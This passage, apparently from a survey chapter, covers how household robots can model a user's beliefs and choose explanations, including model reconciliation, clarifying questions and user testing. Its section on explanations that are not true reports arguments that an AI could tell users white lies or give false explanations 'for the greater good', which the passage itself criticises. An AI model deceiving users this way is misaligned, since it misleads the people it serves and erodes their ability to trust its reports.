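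A kitchen's pantry and refrigerator hide their contents, like covered boxes, so a user has to open them to see what is inside. A user who looks in the pantry and then goes to the refrigerator has considered the pantry, which the final choice alone would not show.

### Choosing a planning task

*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) uses expected information gain to choose among Mouselab tasks. Each task is a branching tree of locations worth −4, −2, 2 or 4 points, and each click deducts 1 point. The simulated players look one, two or three steps ahead and remember either the last two values they uncovered or the last five. The aim is to find the tree that best reveals which of these six combinations of planning depth and memory a player has.

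For each tree, the exact method simulates many sets of games, applies Bayes' rule to each set and averages the reduction in uncertainty. This is slow because each application of the rule requires computing how all six kinds of player would have planned. A neural network trained on simulated games labelled with the exact answers provides a fast approximation. It takes a description of the tree and a set of games, and returns a probability for each combination and a separate estimate of the information gained.

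The table shows the results for trees with two branches at every location. Dubey and colleagues' figures use natural logarithms, so 0.69 is one bit and complete certainty about the six combinations would be 1.79.

| Depth of tree | Information gain, exact | Information gain, fast | Right combination, exact | Right combination, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 17% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 65% | 52% |
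| 4 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 80% | 49% |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 88% | 46% |

The network ranks the trees correctly but is much worse than the exact method at identifying the player. A robot could use such a network to choose a task, then apply Bayes' rule exactly to what the user does.

For these four trees, the rule "pick the deepest tree" gives the same ranking as the network. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of tasks. When they added trees with three branches at each location, size alone no longer predicted the ranking, but the network's ranking still had a correlation above 0.9 with the exact one.

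No tree was best for every purpose. The deepest tree gave the most information about five of the six kinds of player, but the tree of depth 3 gave the most information per click for four of them. Information per click matters if the player is a person with limited patience. When the researchers inferred only how far ahead players looked, a tree of depth 6 gave the most information on average, while a tree of depth 5 better separated the two most similar kinds of player. This last comparison is weak because it appears to rest on one set of games for each kind of player, and the gap nearly disappears in one of the paper's supplementary analyses.

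Dubey and colleagues also report that the tree of depth 2 identified one kind of player perfectly, and they suggest that small tasks can be enough to recognise simple planners. But in their figures, this tree gives no information and is right exactly one time in six, which suggests that the program always gave the same default answer.

The simulated players planned exactly as the program assumed, so the study doesn't show that these trees would be the most informative for people. The best tree depended on the kind of player, which suggests that a robot should choose each task based on what it has already learned about the player. Dubey and colleagues leave that step to future work.

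### Choosing the next demonstration

The same approach works for constraints, which a robot can infer from the detours people make. In the earlier garden example, ten trips multiplied the odds that the kitchen was off limits by about a thousand. If the robot instead picks an errand on which a user with no constraint would go through the kitchen 99.9% of the time, and the user walks around it, that single trip raises the odds by about as much.

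Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate the choice of errand. Their program represents an unknown obstacle with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate at every point in space together with how uncertain the estimate is. It then repeats these steps:

1. Fit the model to the places where demonstrated paths have pressed up against the obstacle.
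2. Draw several possible obstacles from the model.
3. On the edge of each one, find the point where the model is least certain.
4. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest safe path should brush past it.
5. Get a demonstration between them and add it to the data.

The program uses uncertainty at a point as a stand-in for expected information gain, because calculating the gain itself would require the path in advance, and the path depends on the unknown obstacle. The edge near the point may bulge outwards or inwards, and each shape calls for a different start and goal, so the program requests demonstrations for both.

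Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. For a simulated wheeled vehicle and three obstacles, their program correctly classified 99.6% to 100% of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random choice. For a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.2% and 94.2%. Most of the difference was near the edges of the obstacles, which random demonstrations rarely touched.

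In these tests, including those with a real robot arm, the demonstrator was a program that computed a smooth, short path. If a person kept a comfortable distance from an obstacle, the method would estimate its edge in the wrong place. People may also object to running errands that exist only to test them. A household robot could suggest informative errands only when the user needs something anyway, such as the tablecloth from the far side of the kitchen.

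### Updating the user model during an argument

Asking the user is often quicker than arranging a task, and the robot can learn a lot about what the user believes from a disagreement. In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) present Persona, a method that updates a distribution over possible user models as the agent and the user exchange arguments. Each model lists which statements the user takes to be true.

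The worked example has three statements and therefore eight models. In the kitchen, the statements could be "the pantry is the best place to go", "the refrigerator is empty" and "there is ice". The robot starts by giving each model a probability of 12.5%. It then argues that the refrigerator is empty, and that if it is empty, the pantry is the best place to go. The user rates their confidence in this argument at 0.6.

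Persona doesn't take the rating at face value, because people tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. For a rating $\sigma$ above $s$, it uses

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma - s}{1-s}\right)^{1/r},$$

where $s$ is the rating this user gives to an even chance and $r$ is how strongly they distort probabilities. With $s = 0.5$ and $r = 1.5$, a rating of 0.6 becomes a probability of 0.67. Two of the eight models agree with the whole argument, so they share the 67% and rise to 33.5% each. The other six share the remaining 33% and fall to 5.5% each.

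The user then replies that there is no ice, and that without ice the pantry isn't the best place. Persona assigns this argument a probability of 0.9. The two models consistent with it rise to 45% each, the two consistent with the robot's position fall to 3.8% each, and the other four fall to about 0.6% each. These probabilities indicate that the robot should talk about the ice.

The two leading models, which differ only in whether the user thinks the refrigerator is empty, have also become harder to tell apart. The probability that the user believes it is empty has fallen from 78% after the first argument to 53%, although the user said nothing about the refrigerator. This happens because Persona asks for one rating of the whole argument, so it can't tell doubt about the refrigerator from doubt about the pantry. A robot could avoid this by asking about each premise separately.

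Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed data from 184. Participants debated with a chat assistant about whether a fictional venue suited a company event. In each of up to five rounds, they rated the assistant's argument, picked a counterargument from three options and ranked four possible views of the venue. Persona set $s$ and $r$ for each person based on their earlier rounds, then predicted how they would rank the views in the next round.

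In rounds 2 to 4, the method's predictions were significantly better than those of two older methods and two simpler versions, one that used the same $s$ and $r$ for everybody and one that didn't correct the ratings. By round 5, it was still better than the older methods but no longer significantly better than the simpler versions ($p = 0.64$ and $0.43$). In a separate test of how strongly people believed individual arguments, it did better than an older method and the version with shared $s$ and $r$, but not the version without correction ($p = 0.57$).

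The basic update therefore seems to account for most of Persona's performance, and a robot could start without the personal settings. The study compared people's ratings with their own rankings, so it shows that Persona can track what people report, but not whether those reports would predict what they do in a kitchen. Participants also picked their arguments from a menu, while a household robot would have to extract the premises from ordinary speech.

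### Inferring beliefs and goals from conversation

Language models can handle ordinary speech, but they often fail to use what it reveals about the speaker. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this with 390 invented cases in which a user's request rests on a mistaken belief. In one example, a programmer sees a missing-package error and asks the assistant to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it won't help.

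The researchers asked six models to say what the user believed and to propose a solution, either separately or together. Another language model marked the answers out of 100, and its marks agreed well with those of human experts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, averaged 24 across the four subject areas when it only had to propose a solution, and 37 when it was told to infer the user's beliefs and background and use them in the solution. Telling it to reason step by step raised the score only to 26, so more thinking alone doesn't explain the improvement.

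Conversation helped more than instructions did. With ten turns of earlier dialogue, GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions scored 68 and its descriptions of the user's belief rose from 55 to 69. Most of the improvement in its solutions came from the first five turns. Ruan and colleagues also tested giving models the user's belief directly, which generally improved their solutions. When the belief came from a different case, the solutions were worse on average than when the models were given no belief.

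The invented conversations probably make the task too easy, because the researchers discarded cases that didn't contain enough evidence about the user's belief. The results were less encouraging in real coding conversations, where about 47% of instructions were incomplete or wrong for the task, and the assistants noticed and adapted in only 19% of those cases.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) reports that models often correct a user's false claim without acknowledging that the user believes it. If a user wrongly tells a robot "there's a cold can in the refrigerator", the robot should record that the user believes this as well as that it is false. Otherwise it can't work out what to explain.

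*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) looks at goals that a user leaves unstated. Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 problems in five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The simulated user had false beliefs about the starting situation and told the robot only some of their goals. Language models were given the robot's goals, the actual starting situation, the one the user believed in, and the plan the user expected, and had to list all the user's goals.

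None of the models asked a question unprompted, though the instructions asked for an immediate answer. The researchers then had the models write questions, which another language model answered in the user's place. In the block-stacking problems, this raised the share of Google's Gemma 4 answers that were complete and correct from 13% to 42%. But for Qwen 3.5 on problems about planetary rovers, the share fell from 52% to 37%. After asking questions, the models more often added goals that the user didn't have. The share of answers with such goals rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

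Part of the problem was the simulated user, which sometimes listed the goals outright, making the task trivial, and sometimes gave false information. The models were also small enough to run on a single machine, so stronger models might use the answers better. Even so, a robot should check what it concludes from an answer against the user's plan before adding a new goal to its user model. Both tests used written text, and inferring beliefs from what a robot sees and hears is harder.

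### When a question is worth the interruption

Expected information gain counts every reduction in uncertainty, even those that don't affect what the robot does. For example, asking whether the user prefers blue cups might yield a full bit and still waste their time. Before interrupting, the robot should consider the value of the information, meaning how much better it could act once it knew the answer.

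Suppose the robot is on its way to the pantry and has to choose between two explanations, "your brother drank the cold can" and "I'll add ice". The wrong explanation would confuse the user for 10 seconds, and asking a question would take 3 seconds. If the robot estimates that each explanation is equally likely to be right, guessing would waste 5 seconds on average, so it should ask. If it estimates that one is more than 70% likely to be right, it should give that one without asking. If giving both explanations takes 2 seconds longer than giving one, it should give both unless one is more than 80% likely to be right.

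*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to language-model assistants. The assistant proposes several questions, simulates a user with each possible intention to predict the answers, and estimates how much each question would help. It looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question with little value of its own may make a later one useful, which such a method would miss. The instructions in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) forbid the assistant from asking for anything it could look up, which is a sensible restriction for robots too. A robot that can open the pantry door shouldn't ask the user what is inside, unless the aim is to learn what the user believes.

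Some questions also change the beliefs they are meant to measure. Asking "Did you know the refrigerator is empty?" tells the user that it is. "Where would you look for a cold drink?" reveals less, and it concerns something the user can easily report. People are less reliable when describing how they think. Jain and colleagues note that descriptions of one's own planning can be incomplete or inaccurate, so a robot estimating how far ahead a user looks should rely on a well-chosen task. If the user's words and actions disagree, the user may have misdescribed a habit or truthfully described a plan they failed to follow, and the robot can keep both explanations open.

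These records are sensitive. *TOM-SWE* (2025) describes a coding assistant that stores complete past sessions, an analysis of each session and an overall profile of the user. A household robot with a similar memory would record who can't climb the stairs and who struggles to resist doughnuts. It could delete the raw observations and keep only its estimates, but then it couldn't use the observations to correct those estimates if its assumptions turned out to be wrong.

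Much of such a profile may also be guesswork. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured how often 12 language models made claims about users that the evidence didn't support, and found rates of 35% to 49%. In a smaller test over several rounds of conversation, nine of the models steadily added to their lists of inferred attributes, typically by 5 to 15 per round. A robot that saves a guess as a fact will later treat it as evidence, so it should store each belief about the user with its probability and the observation it came from, and let the user see and delete these beliefs.

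## Finding the explanation that changes the user's expectation

Once the robot has a user model, it still has to choose what to say. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat this choice as a search problem. The robot looks for the smallest set of true facts that would make its own plan the best one in the user's updated picture of the situation. In the notation of the earlier sections, it looks for the smallest $E$ such that

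$$A_U^R(\Pi_U^R + E,\ \tau_U^R) = \pi^R,$$

where $\Pi_U^R + E$ is the user's estimated decision space once they have accepted the facts in $E$. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the user plans perfectly, so the condition is simply that no plan in the updated model costs less than the robot's. The model has to describe what the user expects of the robot, which can differ from what the user would do.

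Suppose that fetching a cold can from the refrigerator takes 2 minutes, and that getting a drink from the pantry and adding ice takes 5. The user thinks there is a cold can, so they expect the robot to go to the refrigerator. The robot says, "The refrigerator is empty." If the user knows about the drinks in the pantry and the ice, the 5-minute plan is now the best one left, and the robot doesn't need to explain further. If they know about neither, they have no plan for getting a cold drink, and the trip to the pantry makes no more sense than before until the robot tells them about both.

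### Searching for the smallest explanation

The search starts from the user's model and moves towards the robot's:

1. List every difference between the two models. It may concern the present situation, the goal, or what an action requires, achieves or costs.
2. Find the best plan in the user's model as it stands. If nothing beats the robot's plan, there is nothing to explain.
3. Otherwise, correct one difference and plan again. Do this for each difference in turn.
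4. If no single correction is enough, try pairs, then sets of three, and so on.

The first set of corrections that works is a smallest explanation, because the search has already tried every smaller set. For the user who knows about neither the pantry drinks nor the ice, the robot must plan in eight versions of the kitchen: one with no corrections, three with one, three with two and one with all three. Each additional difference doubles the number of possible versions. To save time, Chakraborti and colleagues start with corrections that affect the robot's plan or the plan that currently looks better.

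Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation "complete" if it makes the robot's plan optimal in the user's updated model. The shortest complete explanation may leave many of the user's errors uncorrected. Their example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. A user who doesn't know this sees the tucking as a wasted step. Telling them that the robot can't move until it has tucked in its arm is enough, even if they never learn about the crouching.

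A complete explanation can stop being enough when the user learns something new. Suppose there are also cold drinks in the garage, 4 minutes away, but the garage is locked and the robot has no key. The user doesn't know about the drinks or the lock. "The refrigerator is empty" satisfies them until they hear about the drinks. They still think the garage is open, so the robot's 5-minute trip to the pantry looks like a mistake again.

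A "monotonic" explanation prevents this, because the robot's plan stays optimal whatever other true facts the user learns. The shortest one here is "The refrigerator is empty and the garage is locked." To find it, the robot searches in the opposite direction, starting with a user who knows everything and looking for the largest set of facts the user could lack, in whole or in part, without another plan looking better. The explanation can leave out the drinks in the garage, but it must say that the garage is locked, because a user who knew everything else would prefer the garage.

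Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems, four from each domain. They created the user models by deleting random parts of the rules for actions.

| Domain | Differences between models | Shortest complete explanation | Shortest monotonic explanation | Time for complete | Time for monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2–3 facts | 3–5 facts | 12–127 s | 305–1,101 s |
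| Planetary rovers | 10 | 1–2 facts | 1–2 facts | 13–105 s | 2,018–3,801 s |
| Deliveries | 5 | 4–5 facts | 4–5 facts | 71–100 s | 9–14 s |

The search shortened the explanation a lot for blocks and rovers, but hardly at all for deliveries, where nearly every difference affected the plan. It slowed sharply as the number of differences grew. In one block problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Replacing the full check for optimality with quicker tests helped, but in two of the delivery problems the quick version stopped at three facts when a complete explanation needed five.

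Requiring the plan to be optimal may also be too strict. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans, and points out that optimal planning is undecidable for systems that combine continuous change with discrete steps, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best plan for them. A household user would probably accept a clearly sensible plan.

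The robot's model can also be wrong. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a system that helps a commander plan the response to a fire. RADAR explained that the commander had to alert the fire chief before sending out rescuers or large fire engines. The commander agreed about the rescuers but rejected the rule for the engines, so RADAR changed its model and planned again. If a user tells a household robot, "No, I bought more this morning," the robot should do the same.

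### Explaining to a user whose knowledge is uncertain

The search assumes that the robot knows the user's model exactly. Besch and colleagues call this unrealistic for assistive robots, because it would be cumbersome for people to describe everything they believe.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the user knows about both the pantry drinks and the ice, and a 30% chance that they know about neither. Sreedharan and colleagues define the robustness of an explanation as the total probability of the user models in which it works. "The refrigerator is empty" has a robustness of 0.7. "The refrigerator is empty, but there are drinks in the pantry and I can add ice" has a robustness of 1, which makes it a "conformant" explanation.

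Which one is better depends on how costly a failure is. If each fact takes 2 seconds to say, the long explanation takes 6 seconds. The short one takes 2, but 30% of the time the user is confused for $c$ seconds and the robot then spends another 4 seconds on the missing facts. On average this comes to

$$2 + 0.3\,(c + 4) = 3.2 + 0.3c$$

seconds. The short explanation is therefore better if the confusion would last less than about 9 seconds. A user standing next to the robot can simply ask "So why the pantry?", but one who has left the room might be confused for much longer.

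Checking every possible user model becomes impractical when many facts are uncertain, since 10 facts already give 1,024 models. Sreedharan and colleagues show that checking two is enough. In the easiest version of the user's model, every uncertain belief is set to make goals as easy as possible to achieve, and in the hardest version every one is set the other way. The robot's plan works in all versions if it works in the hardest, and no plan beats it in any version if none beats it in the easiest. After the robot says "The refrigerator is empty", the pantry plan is the best one in the easiest version, where the user knows about the drinks and the ice, but it fails in the hardest, where the user knows about neither, so the robot has to say more.

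An explanation designed to work for every possible user will tell some of them things they already know. In one of the book's examples, a robot searching a damaged building is unsure about four of its commander's beliefs, which gives 16 possible models of the commander. The conformant explanation, which works for all 16, has three parts, one of which the commander already knew. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such redundancy can annoy users and reduce their trust.

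They suggest asking first, then explaining only what the answer shows is necessary. In the kitchen, if a neutral question such as "What do you think is in the pantry?" took 3 seconds, asking and then explaining would take 6.2 seconds on average, slightly longer than saying everything. But if the missing facts took 20 seconds to explain instead of 4, asking first would take 11 seconds, compared with 22 for saying everything.

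*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) extends the approach to users whose beliefs are represented by probabilities, but still assumes that the agent is certain of its own model.

The robot needs to know less about the user if the user asks about a particular alternative. Someone who asks "Why didn't you go to the refrigerator?" has said which plan they had in mind, so the robot can look for the smallest set of facts that rules it out. Sreedharan and colleagues do this by assuming that the user has a simplified version of the robot's model, in which some facts are missing but none are wrong. In the extreme case, the user knows nothing about the task and thinks any plan would work. The robot can then answer "It's empty" without estimating what the user knows about the pantry. If the user also doubts the pantry plan will work, they have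 to ask about that separately.

### Learning which messages work

Another option is to do without an explicit model of the user's beliefs and learn from other people which messages help. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019), a program learns to predict whether a person who has heard the messages $M$ will find a given step of the robot's behaviour understandable. Writing $L = 1$ if they will and $L = 0$ if they won't, the robot chooses the messages that minimise

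$$C(M) + \alpha \sum_i \left[1 - L(\text{step}_i, M)\right].$$

$C(M)$ is the cost of giving the messages, and $\alpha$ is how much the robot should care about each step that remains puzzling.

The researchers tested this with a simulated warehouse robot that had to take fragile boxes to a station for inspection. They had 45 people watch the robot and mark the steps that made no sense to them, and gave them a new message after each run. Seven people found nothing strange even before the first message, so the researchers left them out. A decision tree, a simple set of learned yes-or-no rules, predicted the other 38 people's labels with 93.5% accuracy. The researchers report no baseline, and if people found most steps understandable, a program that always predicted "understandable" would also have scored well.

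The robot detoured to the station because the box was fragile and fragile boxes need inspection. The tree predicted that people would understand the detour after hearing only about the inspection rule, presumably because they could work out that the box was fragile. With an explicit model that treated the two facts as unrelated, the robot would have had to explain both.

The method assumes that the new user resembles the people who supplied the labels. It could work for a company that sells thousands of similar robots and collects reactions from their owners. It would be less useful for a mistake that only one family makes.

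### Allowing for how the user reasons

Correcting the user's facts is enough only if the user then works out what follows from the corrected facts. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that the original work on model reconciliation assumed the user could reason as well as the planner does.

Because the search assumes the user plans perfectly, it would stop at "The refrigerator is empty", even for a user who has all the facts but plans only two steps ahead. If the robot instead used $A_U^R$, its estimate of the user's planning algorithm, it would find that this user still needs to hear about the ice. The robot would then need to be able to choose statements about the consequences of facts as well as the facts themselves.

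In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest simplifying the problem for such users. The robot presents a version of the task with only the details needed to compare its plan with the alternative, and asks the user to think it through again. In the drink example, these details could be where the drinks are and whether each plan ends with a cold drink.

The order of the facts can also matter. Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) argue in *Order Matters* that people revise their plans during an explanation instead of waiting for the end. If the robot first tells the user who knows about neither the drinks nor the ice that the refrigerator is empty, that user has no plan until they hear the other two facts. If the robot mentions the drinks and the ice first, the user keeps expecting the refrigerator, then switches to the pantry on hearing that the refrigerator is empty.

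Zakershahrak and colleagues asked people to guide someone out of a building after an earthquake by reporting one hazard at a time. A program learned the order people preferred from 66 of the responses, using, among other things, how much each new fact would change the listener's plan. It correctly predicted 23 of 27 responses to new scenarios.

In a second task, other participants received the hazards and had to find a safe route. They found the right route in 26 of 27 cases with the learned order, 41 of 48 with a random order and 8 of 12 with the hazards ordered by distance from the start. The learned order also scored better on a questionnaire about mental workload. But the groups were small and unequal, and the difference between one failure in 27 and seven in 48 could easily be due to chance.

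### Choosing examples for users who infer or imitate

A user who wants to know how a robot behaves in general may learn more from watching it than from a list of facts. The robot then has to choose which examples to show, and the best choice depends on how the user learns from them.

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) studied this with a simulated self-driving car whose passengers needed to learn how it balanced efficiency against keeping its distance from other cars. Passengers can learn much more about this balance when the car speeds up to merge in front of another car than when it drives on an empty road. Huang and colleagues assumed that people infer the car's reward function from what they see it do. This reverses the usual roles in inverse reinforcement learning, because the person infers the reward function and the car picks situations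 that should help them infer it correctly.

A passenger who reasoned perfectly would reject every reward function under which another drive scored even slightly better than the one they saw, so a single example was enough. Real people can't make such fine comparisons, so Huang and colleagues tried five models of less exact passengers. In the most successful model, people reject a reward function only if the best drive under it would look clearly different from the one they saw.

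In the main experiment, 161 people watched the examples chosen for one of these models or for the perfect reasoner, then picked the car's behaviour from four options in each of six new situations. Examples chosen for the best inexact model led to significantly better scores than those chosen for the perfect reasoner ($p = 0.025$), but not significantly better scores than eight random situations ($p = 0.23$). The first result probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers picked the best of five models and tested it on the same data.

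Huang and colleagues then noticed that people overgeneralised. Those who saw the car merge in front of somebody but never behind tended to think it would always merge in front, and they did worse on the missing case than people who had seen neither. The researchers therefore added examples until every type of manoeuvre had appeared. The method then did better than random examples ($p = 0.049$, not corrected for multiple comparisons), while random examples that covered every manoeuvre were not significantly better than ordinary random ones ($p = 0.159$). This is weak evidence for the user model, but the overgeneralisation is worth guarding against. For example, a new user who sees a household robot make trips only to the pantry may conclude that it never uses the refrigerator.

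People may not infer rewards at all. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared users who infer what an agent wants with users who imitate, expecting the agent to do whatever it did in the most similar situation they have seen. They chose examples for each kind of user in three simulated tasks: moving around a grid, playing Pac-Man and prescribing HIV drugs.

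The simulated users generally predicted the agent best from examples chosen for their own way of learning. Inferring rewards worked better on the grid, while imitation gave more accurate predictions in the other two tasks. Lage and colleagues then showed 147 people examples from the grid and the HIV task and asked them to predict what the agent would do in new situations. The study found that people reasoned differently in different contexts, and that matching the examples to their reasoning could improve their predictions.

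Which demonstrations from the kitchen robot are useful depends on how the user learns. A user who infers rewards can learn a lot from watching the robot go past a nearby warm can to get an iced drink further away, because this shows how much it values coldness. A user who imitates needs to see the robot in situations like the ones they will encounter, such as an empty refrigerator on a weekday morning.

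### Testing an explanation on a simulated listener

In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by what it would enable a listener to do. They showed 50 people 24 maps and asked them to write a message for each one to help a partner find a hidden treasure, which produced 1,200 explanations. The partner would see only the area around their own position.

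A language model, DeepSeek-R1, translated each message into a rough policy and a map of promising places. A simulated player then tried to find the treasure with this guidance, and asked for a new translation whenever it got stuck. The score was

$$U = -\alpha \times \text{retranslations} - \beta \times \text{path length} + \gamma \times \text{success rate},$$

where the path length was that of the best successful attempt. Zhou and colleagues used the scores to pick a good, a medium and a bad message for each map, and tested them in three further experiments. One group of 50 people rated the messages, another 50 looked for the treasure without any help, and 150 looked for it with one message per map.

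People with a message took about 8 fewer steps on average than those without. Each improvement in predicted quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, saved about 3.7 steps and raised the helpfulness rating by about 18 points. After controlling for the score, message length did not predict how helpful people found a message. Neither did a simpler simulation, in which the language model chose each move directly instead of first turning the message into a plan.

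The content of the messages also affected path length, which averaged 25 steps with instructions and 34 without. Messages that also gave the treasure's location had slightly higher ratings than those with instructions alone (64.2 against 62.5), though the difference was not significant overall ($p = 0.106$). The advantage was larger on difficult maps, probably because a player who has made a wrong turn can still use the treasure's location but not a list of turns.

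The simulated listener's results sometimes differed from real listeners' ratings. It did badly with 15 long messages that people rated highly, which often counted out the steps. Another 19 messages were short and worked well in the simulation, but people found them less helpful. A robot that relied on the simulation alone would therefore reject some explanations that people like.

These messages told people how to do something, whereas a user in the kitchen wants to know why the robot is doing something. The robot could still use the same method, giving each possible explanation to a simulated user and checking whether that user then expects the trip to the pantry. The simulation would have to include the individual user's beliefs and limits, because Zhou and colleagues' listener has the same knowledge and abilities every time.

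### Acting as the user expects

The robot can sometimes avoid having to explain itself by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the user, which researchers call explicable planning. It looks for a plan that reaches the goal in its own model and is nearly as good as the best plan in the user's model. Such a plan may be inefficient, and sometimes none exists, as when the user expects the robot to fetch a cold can from a refrigerator that is empty.

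Sreedharan and colleagues combine the two approaches by choosing the plan $\pi$ and the explanation $E$ together, to minimise

$$\alpha\, C(\pi) + \beta\, C(E) + \gamma\, C_{IE}(\pi,\ \Pi_U^R + E).$$

The terms are the cost of the plan, the cost of the explanation and a penalty for whatever still puzzles the user afterwards. In one example, a robot in a damaged building can take its best route if it tells the commander that one path is blocked and another is clear. It can also clear a passage through rubble. This takes more work, but the commander only needs to know that the first path is blocked to see it as the best plan. If the cost of explanation is very high, the robot's best choice is to clear the rubble and say nothing.

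In the kitchen, the robot could open the refrigerator on its way to the pantry, so that the user sees it is empty. Suppose this detour adds a minute, a puzzled user counts as 2 minutes, and a short explanation normally counts as 0.1 minutes but as 2 if the user is on the phone:

| What the robot does | Normally | User on the phone but watching | User not watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the pantry in silence | 7 | 7 | 5 |
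| Goes straight to the pantry and explains | 5.1 | 7 | 5.1 |
| Opens the refrigerator first | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A short explanation usually takes the least effort, but the detour is better when talking would interrupt the user. If nobody is watching, the robot should just get the drink. This calculation leaves out a lasting benefit of explaining, which is that a user who has learned that the ice is kept topped up will understand every later trip to the pantry. If the robot takes the detour without explaining, the user keeps the false belief and the robot will have to take the detour again next time.

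### Explanations that work but are not true

Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that bring the user's model closer to the robot's, and this restriction is the only part of their method that requires explanations to be true. If the refrigerator is empty but working, telling a user who knows about the drinks and the ice that it is broken would also make the pantry plan look best to them. This false explanation is as short as the true one, so a search without the restriction could return either. The learned predictor doesn't require true explanations either, and the 2020 survey notes that its messages may be whatever users find satisfying.

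Some researchers think that false explanations could be justified. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to make its user eat healthily. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, describe a search and rescue team after an earthquake. A rescuer takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks several paths, and a teammate asks why. A full answer would have to mention every blockage. When communication is limited, the rescuer could instead say, falsely, that one particular door is blocked, which would explain the route in a single statement. Sreedharan and colleagues compare such cases with the long debate over whether doctors may use placebos or withhold information from patients.

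Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people about this and similar situations. Most were either clearly for or clearly against misleading a teammate "for the greater good". They were more accepting of the white lie about the door, and about 60% approved of telling it to a robot. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, approval disappeared unless the teammate was a robot. People were much more comfortable with a true summary that the rescuer hadn't used in planning, such as "the left and right blocks are not connected". Only 15% objected to giving it to a human teammate.

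The study provides little support for robots that lie to people. The participants judged imaginary emergencies, and the most favourable answers concerned lies told to robots. A lie that people accept only if nobody discovers it is also a poor choice for a machine that someone will use for years.

There are also practical objections to lying. A false belief affects more than the plan it was meant to explain. A user who thinks the refrigerator is broken may throw away the milk or call a repair service. The robot may also be wrong about what is best, and Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that people could judge a harmful lie much more harshly than an honest mistake. They add that lying makes the search for an explanation harder, because there are many more false statements than true ones.

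A true explanation can mislead by omission. The shortest complete explanation does not correct false beliefs that support the robot's plan. In the garage example, the user was satisfied with "The refrigerator is empty" partly because they didn't know about the drinks in the garage. A monotonic explanation deals with the errors that could affect this plan, but not with other errors that might matter to the user. If the robot knows that the user is about to go to the garage for something else, it should mention the lock, even though its plan makes sense without that information.

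## Testing the user model and its explanations with people

A successful explanation is weak evidence of a good user model. Almost anyone surprised to see the robot walk to the pantry would be helped by hearing that the refrigerator is empty, so a robot that told everyone this would often seem to understand its users. A test therefore has to check both the estimates and the explanations, and whether using the estimates improves the explanations.

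### A test in five steps

The tester starts with simulated users because their beliefs and limits are known. The estimation program has to recover these from about as many trips as a real household would supply. In the faulty refrigerator example, one trip distinguished a two-step planner from a four-step planner 90% of the time, and the majority answer from three trips would be right 97% of the time. A program that does much worse contains an error. If it gives the same answer for every simulated user, it is probably just repeating its starting assumptions.

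The tester should also simulate users who break the program's assumptions. An impatient user takes the lukewarm can just as a two-step planner does, so a program that models only planning depth will report a depth of two with high confidence. The output doesn't reveal the mistake, so the tester notices it only because they know what they simulated. They can then add impatience to the program's list of hypotheses.

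Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, ran a small version of this check. Their simulated robot puts away a ball and a teddy bear for a user who tells it where to start. The researchers gave the user a preference for the ball and a false belief about where it was, and the program recovered both in two scenarios the researchers had picked. When only one toy was left, the program's estimate of the user's preference became almost even between the two toys, because the robot would do the same thing next whichever toy the user preferred. A program that treated the preference as lasting would have kept the evidence from the earlier steps.

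Nobody can look up a real person's planning depth, so the next step is to test predictions. The tester finds a situation in which rival models disagree, writes down what each one predicts, and observes what the person does. For example, the user who never goes to the pantry may wrongly believe it is empty, or may be unable to open its stiff door. The tester props the door open. Suppose the false-belief model now gives a trip to the pantry a probability of 10%, in case the user glances inside, and the stiff-door model gives it 80%. If the user goes to the pantry, the odds shift by a factor of 8 towards the stiff-door model. If they go to the refrigerator instead, the odds shift by a factor of 4.5 towards the false-belief model.

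One of the rival models should be a baseline that predicts the user will do what they usually do. A user model fails this step if it predicts no better than the baseline in situations where the two disagree, even if it predicts ordinary trips well. If all the models predict badly, the true one is probably not on the list, a problem called misspecification.

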